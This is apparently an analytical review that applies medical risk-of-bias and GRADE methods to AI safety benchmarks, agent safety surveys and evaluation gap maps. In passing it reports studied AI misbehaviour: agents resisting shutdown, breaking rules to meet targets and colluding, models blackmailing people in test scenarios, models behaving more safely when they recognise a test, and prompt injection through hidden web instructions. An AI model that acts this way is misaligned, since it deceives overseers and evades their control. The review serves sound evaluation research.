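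The trial's main result leaves open whether AI helped novices. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, that interval corresponds to a success rate with AI of about 1.6% to 17%. The trial therefore makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models would have let most novices succeed, but it can't rule out that they more than doubled a novice's chances.

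Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They acknowledge this, but write in their summary that the models "did not substantially increase" completion, a stronger claim than the interval supports.

RoB 2 has no domain for funding. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Staff at several AI companies also helped with the design and operations. The funders had no authority over the design, and the blinding would have made it hard for anyone to bias the results. Still, a sponsor can influence a trial before it starts, for instance by suggesting tasks so hard that almost nobody finishes. Nothing suggests that this happened here, and the low completion rates surprised the researchers,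 but an assessor should have somewhere to record the risk.

### How GRADE lowers certainty

GRADE rates all the evidence on a question together. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) describes four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Evidence from other studies of treatments usually starts at low, because the groups they compare may differ in ways that affect the outcome. Reviewers then consider five reasons to lower the rating, taking off one level for each serious problem and two for each very serious one.

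Suppose a regulator asks whether today's AI models help novices produce viruses, and the only evidence is the trial by Hong and colleagues.

Risk of bias is the first reason to lower a grade, but it doesn't lower the grade here. Inconsistency means that studies disagree without a good explanation, which can't happen with only one study.

Indirectness means that the studies addressed a somewhat different question from the one being asked. The regulator wants to know about current models, but the trial tested models from mid-2025. Participants also worked on separate tasks and didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain the materials. These differences justify lowering the rating by at least one level.

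Imprecision is a more serious problem. A rough guide is to consider lowering the rating if the interval extends below 0.75 or above 1.25, and this one goes far beyond both. Another rule of thumb is to have about 400 events, and the trial had nine successes, so lowering the rating by two levels seems fair.

The last reason is publication bias, where studies go unpublished because of what they found. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of 14 small studies of a haemorrhoid treatment, most with heavy sponsor involvement, that all seemed to show large benefits. A regulator should at least ask whether AI companies have run similar trials privately.

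Indirectness and imprecision alone lower the rating from high to very low, so a trial with a low risk of bias can still leave the regulator's question almost entirely unanswered.

A map's makers can't apply GRADE to a cell, because GRADE rates the answer to a question and a cell contains only a list of studies. GRADE belongs in the review that fills a synthesis gap. For the map itself, the makers need to rate each evaluation. They can't use RoB 2 to rate benchmarks, because benchmarks have no participants to randomise and Higgins and colleagues don't allow users to add domains to the tool.

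### BetterBench, BenchRisk and missing error bars

AI researchers have built their own checklists for benchmarks. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria. A benchmark earns 0, 5, 10 or 15 points on each criterion, and the points are averaged within each of four stages: design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. At least two people scored each benchmark independently and then agreed on a result.

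Some of the criteria concern bias, such as whether the developers validated their automatic scoring and guarded against test questions ending up in training data. Many others concern convenience, such as a quick-start guide, code comments, a licence and a contact person, which help people use a benchmark but don't make its scores more accurate. Reuel and colleagues define a high-quality benchmark as interpretable, clear about its purpose and usable, so their tool does what they intended, but it isn't a risk-of-bias tool.

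McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, come closer. Their tool, BenchRisk, lists 57 ways in which a benchmark could mislead someone making a decision, and 196 safeguards. Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1 and a likelihood that starts at 1, the worst case. Safeguards reduce one or both, and the benchmark earns the resulting fall in risk as points:

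points = (original severity × 1) − (remaining severity × remaining likelihood)

For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like can tune a model to it. BenchRisk gives this risk a severity of 0.8. Restricting runs cuts the likelihood by 0.7, so the remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the benchmark earns 0.56 points for the reduction. BenchRisk totals the points separately for comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity.

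The severities and reductions are expert guesses, and assessors don't always agree on which safeguards a benchmark has. When five of the paper's co-authors scored the same benchmark, they agreed unanimously on 117 of the 196 safeguards, with a kappa of 0.53. McGregor and colleagues also scored benchmarks from public documents and let makers raise their scores by disclosing more. A benchmark with a good but undisclosed safeguard scores the same as one without it, so the scores reflect both how much makers report and how biased their benchmarks are.

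BetterBench and BenchRisk sometimes reward opposite choices. Benchmark makers earn points on BetterBench for publishing their test data and on BenchRisk for keeping their evaluator or answers private. Both choices are sensible, because open data lets researchers check a benchmark and closed data stops models from learning it. McGregor and colleagues accept that safeguards for decision-makers can make a benchmark less useful to scientists.

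Benchmark papers generally report uncertainty poorly. A 2025 review by Bean and colleagues, cited by Ulurmak and Kurban, found that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If one model scores 80% on 200 questions and another scores 75%, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +13 points, treating the two sets of answers as independent, so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

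Leaving out a score's confidence interval is a reporting failure that readers can often fix by estimating a rough interval from the score and the number of questions. They can't correct a biased score this way. If half the questions leaked into a model's training data, adding more questions of the same kind would narrow the interval but leave the score biased.

### Six sources of bias in benchmarks

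A risk-of-bias tool needs an ideal to compare results with. For RoB 2, that ideal is the result of a large randomised trial without flaws. For a benchmark, a reasonable ideal is the score a model would get if it answered fresh questions of the same kind, the testers tried as hard as a real user would, the marking was accurate, and the model behaved as it does outside tests. Six things commonly cause scores to differ from this ideal.

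| Domain | Question for the assessor | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Test material in training data | Could the model have learned the questions or answers? | Abilities look greater, and refusals look more reliable |
| Weak elicitation | Did testers use the tools, prompts and number of attempts that a capable user would? | Danger looks smaller |
| Errors of the automated judge | Did people check its marks, and is its error rate small compared with the rate it measures? | Either direction |
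| Recognition of the test | Could the model tell that it was a test, and did anyone check whether this changed its behaviour? | The model looks safer |
| Selective reporting | Did the testers fix the metric and model version in advance and publish every run? | Towards the result the publisher wants |
| Conflict of interest | Does whoever ran or published the test gain from a particular result? | Towards that result |

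RoB 2 has no real counterpart to the bias that arises when a model has trained on test material, because patients can't memorise the outcome of a drug trial. The direction of this bias depends on the test. A model that has seen a hacking exam looks more dangerous than it is, while a model that has learned to refuse the specific requests in a benchmark looks safer than it is.

Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do. The effort people put into it varies widely, even when they have the same tools. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, some participants hardly used the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. A benchmark result depends on the testers' effort rather than the users'. Effort matters a great deal in attacks on safeguards, because an attack that works 2% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

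Judge errors correspond to RoB 2's measurement domain, but they matter more in safety benchmarks than in trials. RoB 2 mainly covers errors that differ between groups, because a trial compares groups. A safety benchmark often reports an absolute rate, which even an impartial judge can distort. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, and the judge misses 10% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The reported rate will be about 5.9%, nearly six times the true rate. Some judges are also biased, and Ulurmak and Kurban cite evidence that AI judges favour their own output.

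A model that recognises a test is like a patient in a drug trial who knows what they are taking. Drug researchers can address this with a placebo, and AI testers can make their tasks look like ordinary use, or compare how a model behaves when it has reason to think someone is monitoring it with how it behaves when it doesn't.

RoB 2's check for selective reporting applies to safety evaluations almost unchanged. A developer can try several prompts, judges and model versions and publish only the combination that looks best, just as a drug company can measure pain on several scales and report the most favorable one.

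The case for the conflict-of-interest domain is weaker. A conflict is a motive rather than an error, and Higgins and colleagues already treat vested interests as a cause of selective reporting, so rating conflicts separately could penalise the same problem twice. But an AI developer often builds the model, picks the test, runs it and decides what to publish, and outsiders can't check most of those steps. A compromise is to record the conflict without letting it set the overall rating, and to use it when other answers are missing. For example, an assessor could give an independent laboratory, but not the model's developer, the benefit of the doubt about an unreported detail.

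A benchmark can have none of these six faults and still test the wrong thing, which is closer to the problem GRADE calls indirectness.

### The six domains applied to AILuminate

*AILuminate* (2025) introduces version 1.0 of a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium whose members include AI companies. The benchmark tests how chatbots respond to hazardous requests, and the result to appraise is a chatbot's published score.

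The makers keep the evaluator or its answers private and restrict on-demand testing. They also considered the risk that a vendor might sell the same prompts to several organisations. This supports a low-risk rating for training data, as long as the test prompts stay private too.

The risk rating for elicitation depends on how people use the score. If the claim is that a chatbot safely handles plain requests from ordinary users, testers only need to make such requests, and the risk is low. The risk is high if someone cites the same score as evidence that the chatbot would resist a determined attacker.

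McGregor and colleagues give points to WinoGrande, a test of common sense, for marking answers against a fixed list. AILuminate gets none for this because its automated evaluator has to judge free-form replies. A few mistakes by the evaluator hardly matter when a chatbot fails often, but they could make up most of the recorded failures of a very safe chatbot.

A model can still recognise a test when the prompts are private. A blunt request for something dangerous may look like a test even to a model that has never seen it, so this domain also raises some concerns.

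Restricting runs makes it harder for a developer to test twenty versions of a model and publish only the best score. The risk of selective reporting is low if MLCommons publishes every official score, but higher if developers can withhold poor ones.

MLCommons has a conflict of interest because its benchmark can make some of its members' products look good or bad. A second, less obvious conflict involves BenchRisk. *AILuminate* includes a questionnaire about failures and safeguards, which it describes as the pre-release version of a general tool for checking benchmarks. The questionnaire covers nearly the same five dimensions as BenchRisk and appears to be an early version of it. AILuminate's points from BenchRisk therefore reflect a list that AILuminate's makers had already worked through, an advantage older benchmarks didn't have.

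Overall, the score raises some concerns as a measure of responses to plain requests, and it has a high risk of bias as a measure of resistance to attack. A single rating for AILuminate would not show this difference.

### GRADE applied to AI agents

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) applied GRADE to research on making AI agents safer. It reviewed 38 studies and rated the evidence for nine claims, seven as very low and two as moderate.

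One of the nine claims is that blocking unsafe actions reduces the share of tasks that agents complete safely and correctly. In the only study, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues start the claim's rating at high and lower it one level each for study limitations, a narrow setting and imprecision, which leaves it at very low. They publish the rules for each deduction, so anyone can redo the ratings.

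Some of the rules are questionable, such as starting every claim at high when GRADE would usually start non-randomised studies at low. Starting at high is defensible for many AI experiments, because testers can run the same model on the same tasks with and without a safeguard, which removes the differences between groups that make patient studies unreliable. Dantas and colleagues say that readers who prefer the stricter start should lower every rating by one level. But low is two levels below high, so the stricter start would lower both moderate claims to very low, like the rest.

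The moderate ratings look too high. One is for the claim that no AI agent scores above 60% on a comprehensive safety benchmark, which rests on a 2024 test of 16 agents. Agents have changed a lot since then, yet the claim's rating wasn't lowered for indirectness. The other is for the claim that language models can translate plain-language rules into formal logic with over 90% correct syntax, but three of the four studies cited for it don't involve AI agents.

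Dantas and colleagues also treat reliance on a single study as imprecision, which Schünemann and colleagues advise against. The 2024 test had 2,000 cases, enough to measure a score of 60% to within about two percentage points. A second study would still be valuable, mainly because the first might have a hidden flaw. The ratings also leave out publication bias, because the search wasn't designed to detect it.

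One person screened the studies. In September 2026, three of the paper's authors screened the results of a repeated search and agreed well (kappa = 0.81). This check covered only titles and abstracts, so no second person repeated the full-text screening or the bias ratings. Cochrane advises that two people should ideally rate certainty independently.

In this limited check, all three screeners accepted 11 papers that the review had missed, ten of which were already available at the time of the original search. They also rejected the three included papers that don't involve agents. The seven very low ratings are probably still about right, since each of those claims rests on one or two studies in narrow settings. Readers shouldn't rely much on the two moderate ratings until someone else has redone them.

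### One score or separate judgements?

Medical reviewers have argued about quality scores for decades. In an older edition of its handbook, Cochrane "emphatically discouraged" scales with a summary score. The main problem with such scores is that strengths can hide a serious fault. BetterBench's design stage has 14 criteria, including validated automatic scoring. A benchmark with an unvalidated automatic judge could get 0 for that criterion and 15 for each of the others. Its average would be 13.9, and Reuel and colleagues consider 10 or more reasonably good. RoB 2 bases its overall rating on the worst domain, so under that rule the same benchmark could be at high risk of bias.

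Separate judgements can also be flawed. *Recommendations by Cochrane Review Groups for assessment of the risk of bias* examined the advice that Cochrane's own groups gave reviewers. The recommended scales had faulty items, but some groups that preferred separate components also included ones unrelated to bias.

Scores have practical advantages. McGregor and colleagues point out that people who rely on benchmarks would otherwise have to spend considerable time studying each one. A map's makers also need to give each bubble a single colour. The worst-domain rule may turn every bubble red, which wouldn't help readers choose between benchmarks. All 26 benchmarks that McGregor and colleagues scored had significant risk in at least one of the five dimensions.

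RoB 2 and GRADE both end in a single rating, so the disagreement is about whether a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. Strengths elsewhere usually can't make up for bias. For example, clear documentation doesn't remove leaked questions from a model's training data. A map could colour each bubble by its worst domain rating and offer a filter for each of the six domains. A reader worried about models recognising that they are being tested could then hide every evaluation with that problem.

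Appraising a study with RoB 2 can take about six hours of staff time. A team that can't appraise everything could start with the cells that contain only one or two evaluations, because a single biased result there can make a risk look tested when it isn't.

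## Does a well-filled cell mean that a risk is well measured?

A risk may be poorly measured even if its cell is full. The evaluations in the cell may all test the risk in the same way, give conflicting results, or measure something other than the risk, and a count of them doesn't show this. A gap map draws attention to its empty cells, and a funder may assume that the full ones need no more work.

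The closest existing study to a gap map of safety evaluations is Li and colleagues' survey of 40 benchmarks for AI agents. They recorded which of ten risks each benchmark tests and six features of how it tests them.

### Forty benchmarks, ten risks

| Risk | Example | Benchmarks with this as a main target |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents interacting | Agents collude to fix prices | 9 |
| Memory | An attacker plants false information in an agent's stored notes | 7 |
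| Autonomy and control | An agent resists being shut down | 6 |
| Privacy | An agent sends private data to an outsider | 6 |
| Prompt injection | An agent obeys an instruction hidden in a web page | 5 |
| Tool misuse | An agent emails the wrong person | 5 |
| Direct misuse | An agent runs a phishing campaign for a user | 4 |
| Goal misalignment | An agent breaks a rule to meet a target | 4 |
| Physical and wider environment | A household robot creates a hazard | 3 |
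| Robustness | An agent acts safely with one wording of a request but not another | 0 |

The counts add up to 49 because some benchmarks have more than one main target.

Multi-agent risk has the most benchmarks, with nine, but all of them run in a sandbox (a test environment sealed off from real systems) and give the agents a fixed set of tools. None tests how one agent's error spreads through a group working on live systems. Six of the nine measure only safety, so a group of agents that refused every task could look perfectly safe.

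Researchers have good reason to use a sandbox, since nobody should test price-fixing on a real market. Nine similar benchmarks are also useful checks on each other, but they can't show whether their results hold when agents have more freedom.

The memory row has a more specific gap. Six of its seven benchmarks are devoted to memory, and all six involve attacks. None of them tests a failure that can happen without an attacker. When an agent's working memory fills up, the software summarises it, and the summary may leave out a safety instruction. Li and colleagues cite a user whose agent started deleting the user's inbox despite having been told to confirm before acting.

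No benchmark mainly targets robustness, though seven touch on it. This may be partly because the survey excludes benchmarks that measure only task performance. That rule could easily exclude a test of whether agents behave consistently, even if its results matter for safety.

The whole collection is also fairly uniform:

| Design feature | Most common choice | Benchmarks (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of pressure to misbehave | The agent's environment, such as a hidden instruction | 13 |
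| Realism | Sandbox | 34 |
| Agent's powers | Fixed set of tools | 26 |
| Scoring | Fixed rules | 28 |
| What counts as a failure | A single forbidden action | 16 |
| Usefulness of the agent | Not measured | 24 |

Li and colleagues argue that unrealistic evaluations make agents look safer than they are. They contrast OpenAgentSafety, which uses real tools and found unsafe behaviour in 50–86% of vulnerable tasks, with ToolEmu, where a language model simulates the tools and the failure rate was 23.9%. This isn't a fair comparison, because 23.9% is the rate for the safest agent in ToolEmu, and the two benchmarks use different tasks. Measuring the effect of realism would require running the same tasks on the same models with real and simulated tools.

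### Twelve models on four benchmarks

Li and colleagues also tested whether four of the benchmarks rank models' safety similarly. AgentHarm measures whether agents carry out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure how vulnerable agents are to prompt injection, and ODCV-Bench measures whether agents break rules to meet a target. The rankings differed sharply. Of the 12 models, Grok 4.20 was the least safe on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo.

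To summarise the agreement, they used Kendall's *W*. Each benchmark ranks the models from safest to least safe, and each model's ranks are added up. With four benchmarks and 11 models (one of the 12 didn't complete AgentHarm), perfect agreement would give the safest model a total of 4 and the least safe a total of 44. If the rankings were unrelated, the totals would bunch around 24. *W* measures how widely they spread:

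*W* = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

Here *m* is the number of benchmarks, *n* is the number of models, and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. *W* is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every model has the same total.

The published result is *W* = 0.10, with *p* = 0.94. Unrelated rankings give an average *W* of 1/*m*, which is 0.25 for four benchmarks, so a *W* of 0.10 is no sign of agreement. The *p*-value means that unrelated rankings would produce a *W* of at least 0.10 about 94% of the time. The test could still miss modest agreement, because with so few models *W* would have to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant. Recalculating *W* from the published scores gives 0.15, or 0.19 with the usual correction for ties, and both are still below 0.25.

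This doesn't show that any of the benchmarks is invalid, because they cover three different risks. A model that refuses harmful requests from users may still follow instructions hidden in an email. Only AgentDojo and InjecAgent test the same risk, so only a disagreement between those two would be surprising. But InjecAgent barely ranks the models, since ten of the 11 scored zero and the other, Grok 4.20, failed one case in 50.

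The AgentDojo scores are also odd. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted all 50 attacks on InjecAgent but gave in to every attack on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues attribute this to highly capable agents following all instructions, including planted ones, and they note that the models' rankings were similar across most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. But the rankings would be just as consistent if the scoring had been reversed by mistake, so that resisting an attack counted as a failure.

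There is no direct evidence that this happened, but it would change the conclusion. Reversing the AgentDojo scores raises *W* to about 0.45, or 0.56 corrected for ties, which would be significant agreement (*p* ≈ 0.01). Grok 4.20 would then rank last on all four benchmarks. Li and colleagues have released summaries of their results, so someone should be able to check this.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a later study, found disagreement between benchmarks without relying on AgentDojo. It ranked 18 models on AgentHarm, InjecAgent and R-Judge, which asks models to spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions. Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm but second-last on InjecAgent. On R-Judge, it correctly judged only 4% of the harmless records safe, the lowest share of any model. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect incompetence, because an agent that tries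 to do harm and fails counts as safe.

Wang and colleagues stress that benchmarks of different behaviours needn't agree, so a developer choosing a model can't use one score in place of another. *DeepSight* (2026), a toolkit for testing model safety, shows something similar for severe risks, where none of the 14 models came first on more than two dimensions. But the models' overall scores were within about 13 percentage points of each other, so some of the first places may be due to chance.

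### When benchmarks test the same harm

Disagreement within a cell is more worrying, because the benchmarks there are supposed to measure the same thing. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) compares five benchmarks of harmful chatbot replies, all based on the usage policies of major AI companies. It pairs each benchmark's prompts with each benchmark's scoring method and tests all 25 combinations on 13 open models.

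The scoring method made a huge difference. These are approximate results for the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions. Every method scored the same replies:

| Scoring method taken from | What it looks for | Replies rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any kind of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything ethically concerning | 35% |
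| HEx-PHI | A serious breach of policy | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 12% |

Across all the benchmarks, changing the scoring method shifted results more than changing the prompts for only eight of the 13 models, a finding that Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat as suggestive. The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same ranks whatever the method. The models in the middle moved much more, which is a problem for a buyer who needs the benchmarks to agree in order to choose between them. One of these models, which had been fine-tuned for finance, moved across nine places out of 13.

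Agreement also depended on the type of harm. The benchmarks ranked models similarly for fraud and adult content, but not for privacy, political campaigning or hate. People can probably agree more easily on whether a reply helps with fraud than on whether it invades someone's privacy. A map might show five benchmarks for fraud and five for privacy, but the fraud benchmarks would support a firmer conclusion.

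Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, made a broader comparison of 53 models on 56 benchmarks of safety and ability. They grouped the benchmarks by what each one's makers said it measured, then calculated how similarly each pair ranked the models. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse order and around 0 for unrelated orders. Pairs within the groups for refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content often had correlations near or below zero.

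A shared format was a better predictor than a shared subject of whether two benchmarks ranked models similarly. For example, the rankings from a multiple-choice test of refusal were closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from refusal tests in which a language model judged free-form replies. If most benchmarks in a cell share a format, their agreement may come partly from the format.

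Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that a benchmark is bad. Desai and colleagues compare safety to the Apgar score for newborn babies, which combines five signs that don't have to rise and fall together. "Bias" may also cover several things that are only loosely related, in which case its row on the map is too broad and the mapmakers should split it.

Benchmarks can agree when they test the same behaviour. Wang and colleagues adjusted for the models' general knowledge and found a correlation of 0.72 between scores on AgentHarm and on a separate test of whether models give harmful replies to users who try to get round their safeguards. Only 19 models had both scores, and the 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97, so the strength of the link is uncertain.

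### Do safety scores just measure ability?

Two benchmarks can also agree because both mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested dozens of models and found that many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general ability and with the computing power used in training. A developer could then present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They also warned that a low correlation with ability doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

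Later work suggests that the link holds for some benchmarks but far from all. Desai and colleagues found that scores on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with scores on ability benchmarks than with each other. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with ability was strongly negative, meaning that more capable models tended to do worse.

The best example is BBQ, which is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for new models. A typical question says that a man and a woman often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may name the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. A row on bias that contained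 only BBQ would therefore measure bias less well than it appeared to.

The link between knowledge and safety scores can depend on how a single benchmark is scored. On R-Judge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between knowledge, measured by the MMLU exam, and the average accuracy on safe and unsafe records. The correlation was only 0.16 for accuracy on safe records alone.

R-Judge's official score is also a problem because it is an F1 score, which gives no direct credit for recognising safe records. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a model that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69. That is higher than five of the 21 models tested scored, even though those five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

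Results also depend on which models are tested. Wang and colleagues' first seven models showed an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. More capable models also seemed more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, but the correlation between ability and safety weakened from −0.44 with 21 models to −0.16 with 40.

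Some safety scores hardly correlate with ability. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) measured how readily models choose dangerous tools and compared the results with scores on LMArena, a widely used measure of general language ability. The correlation between safety and ability was about 0.10. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and also among the most likely to choose dangerous tools.

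A test of whether a model *can* help make a weapon is meant to measure ability, so its scores should correlate with those of other ability tests. A high correlation is a problem when a benchmark is meant to measure what a model tends to do but mostly measures its ability. The map should therefore record whether each evaluation is meant to measure ability or tendency.

### From a score to a risk

Even an accurate score doesn't say how often people will encounter the harm. Yu and colleagues propose a simple adjustment:

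estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real requests that fall into a category. They take it from WildChat, a collection of about a million requests to a chatbot, and take refusal rates from AIR-Bench 2024. For Claude 3 Haiku, the results are:

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Estimated frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 5.93% | 1 in 87 requests |
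| Violence and extremism | 0.848 | 0.79% | 1 in 830 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.14% | 1 in 15,000 |
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.05% | 1 in 91,000 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix because the table in the main text is wrong, even in the latest version. It lists refusal rates of 0.806 for violence and 0.848 for sexual content. With those rates, the formula gives about 0.0015 for violence and 0.009 for sexual content, but the table shows 0.0115 and 0.0012. The two rows have each other's refusal rates and results. After correction, sexual content comes out about ten times as frequent as violence.

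On the benchmark, the model fails about nine times as often on sexual content as on self-harm. In estimated use, it fails about a thousand times as often, because requests for sexual content are much more common.

The formula assumes that a model refuses real requests at the same rate as the benchmark's requests, many of which were written by a language model. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that WildChat's users may not be typical. More importantly, the formula leaves out severity. Hardly anyone asks for help with a biological weapon, so that risk would rank near the bottom, although a single successful attack could kill thousands.

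Yu and colleagues include severity in a separate example on teenagers' mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts that cause injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of harm was still about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT than Claude.

Map makers shouldn't build estimates of real-world exposure into their counts, since a product's popularity can change within months while the evaluation stays the same. They could instead mark the evaluations that have such an estimate and link to it.

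### What a cell should show besides a count

Four pieces of information would make a full cell much easier to interpret.

The map could show how much the designs in a cell vary. For the nine multi-agent benchmarks, it could show that all nine use sandboxes and fixed tools and that six don't measure usefulness. A funder would then see that a tenth benchmark of the same kind would add little, while one that gave agents wider powers would test something new. The map should also show scoring methods, given how much they changed the results for ForbiddenQuestions.

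The number of evaluations in a cell doesn't show how good they are. Risk-of-bias ratings cover part of their quality, but not whether the evaluations agree with each other. If someone has run several of them on the same models, the map should report how closely their rankings of the models matched and how many models were ranked. Low agreement would be a reason to check how the evaluations define the risk before funding another one.

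The filter for the newest model tested is also useful in well-filled cells. Among the nine multi-agent benchmarks, the published results for PsySafe are based on GPT-3.5, while those for MAGPIE include GPT-5.

Finally, the map could flag benchmarks that no longer separate models. Desai and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if the gap between the best and median models' scores is less than 5% of the scale. That rule would flag InjecAgent for the models that Li and colleagues tested. InjecAgent should stay on the map, though, because 42% of its attacks succeeded against Llama 4 Maverick, the model left out of the calculation of *W*.

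## Are easily measured harms over-represented, and what does an empty cell mean?

Some harms are much easier to test for than others. A researcher can check in an afternoon whether a chatbot uses slurs, by sending it a few hundred prompts and scoring the replies. Checking whether a year of relying on a chatbot weakens people's judgement requires following many volunteers for that year. Even if the two harms mattered equally, a gap map would probably show far more tests for slurs.

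Publication bias in medical research is a narrower version of this problem. Suppose 20 teams test a useless drug. One finds a benefit by chance and publishes it, and the other 19 don't publish their results. Anyone who reads the literature will think the drug works.

Reviewers usually look for publication bias with a funnel plot. Each dot is a study, with the size of the effect on the horizontal axis and the precision of the estimate on the vertical axis. Large trials cluster near the true effect at the top, and small ones scatter to both sides at the bottom, so the dots form an upside-down funnel. If researchers have left small trials with disappointing results unpublished, one bottom corner of the funnel is empty.

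A funnel plot only works if all the studies estimate the same quantity, and safety evaluations don't. One benchmark might report that 40% of attacks succeed, another that a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, and a third that it scores 60% on a virology exam. These results have no true value in common, so a lopsided plot wouldn't suggest that any are missing. An empty cell also gives a reviewer nothing to plot. The method could eventually work for trials of whether AI helps novices in the laboratory, since they can all report the ratio of success rates with and without AI, but reviewers generally want at least ten trials before using it.

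### Four filters

A useful evaluation has to go through four steps before it can benefit a map's readers. Someone has to build it, publish it or at least mention that it exists, and report all the important results, including the unwelcome ones. The map makers' search then has to find it. Publication bias in the medical sense covers only the publication and reporting steps.

Modest differences at each filter can add up to a large one. Suppose two harms each need 100 evaluations. For the harm that is easy to measure, the chances of passing the building, publication and search filters are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9. For the hard one, they are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. (All these figures are invented.)

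| Stage | Easy harm | Hard harm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Built | 60 | 20 | 3 |
| Published | 54 | 10 | 5.4 |
| Found by the search | 49 | 6 | 8.1 |

The map shows about eight times as many evaluations of the easily measured harm as of the hard-to-measure one, though the need is equal. Reporting can widen the difference. If the map includes only evaluations with a separately reported result, and 90% of evaluations of the easily measured harm meet that condition but only 50% of the others do, the ratio rises to about 15.

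The same numbers show that an empty cell can be misleading. Suppose a cell for the hard harm needs only ten evaluations. Each has a 6% chance of reaching the map, so the cell stays empty 54% of the time (0.94¹⁰). The chance that nobody builds any of the ten is only 11% (0.8¹⁰), so in about four out of five such empty cells, someone has built an evaluation that the map doesn't show.

### What gets built

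Text-only tests are cheap to run. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) estimates that trying one more version of an experiment on an AI model takes seconds and costs pennies. Experiments on people require recruitment, payment and ethical review, and can take weeks, as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues did.

Even a good text-only test is expensive to build. According to Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024), a suite of high-quality evaluations can take a small team several months of full-time work, and running the tests is often only about 10% of the total cost. A team with a fixed budget therefore has a reason to choose a harm that somebody already knows how to measure.

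Bias is one example. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that openly prejudiced statements are easy to spot and fairly easy to train out of a model. Models trained this way still describe different groups of people in subtly different terms, which is harder to measure.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on what developers choose to measure, in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* They examined 186 reports by developers on new models and 248 later sources, scored how much detail each gave on seven kinds of social impact, and interviewed ten people who work for developers. Sensitive content, such as hate speech, received the most consistent attention. One interviewee said this was because people know how to measure it, whereas the other categories are "fairly nebulous and hard to measure". Others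 said that companies worry about toxic output because it damages their reputation.

Difficulty doesn't explain everything, though. Averaging the published quarterly scores by year, weighted by the number of models, gives these results on a scale from 0 (no evaluation reported) to 3 (a detailed report):

| Type of impact | 17 models from 2022 | 47 models from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 1.1 | 0.8 |
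| Bias and representation | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Environmental costs | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Environmental costs had the highest score of the four in 2022, so developers are clearly able to report them. An interviewee said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and companies didn't want to look bad. Ease of measurement may explain why sensitive content now scores highest, but it can't explain why the score for environmental costs fell so far.

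Company policy also influences which tests get built. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the documents in which 12 companies explain how they will manage severe risks. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, and the documents concentrate on set categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. A company may do more than its document promises, but a team that follows such a document will mostly build tests for the risks it lists.

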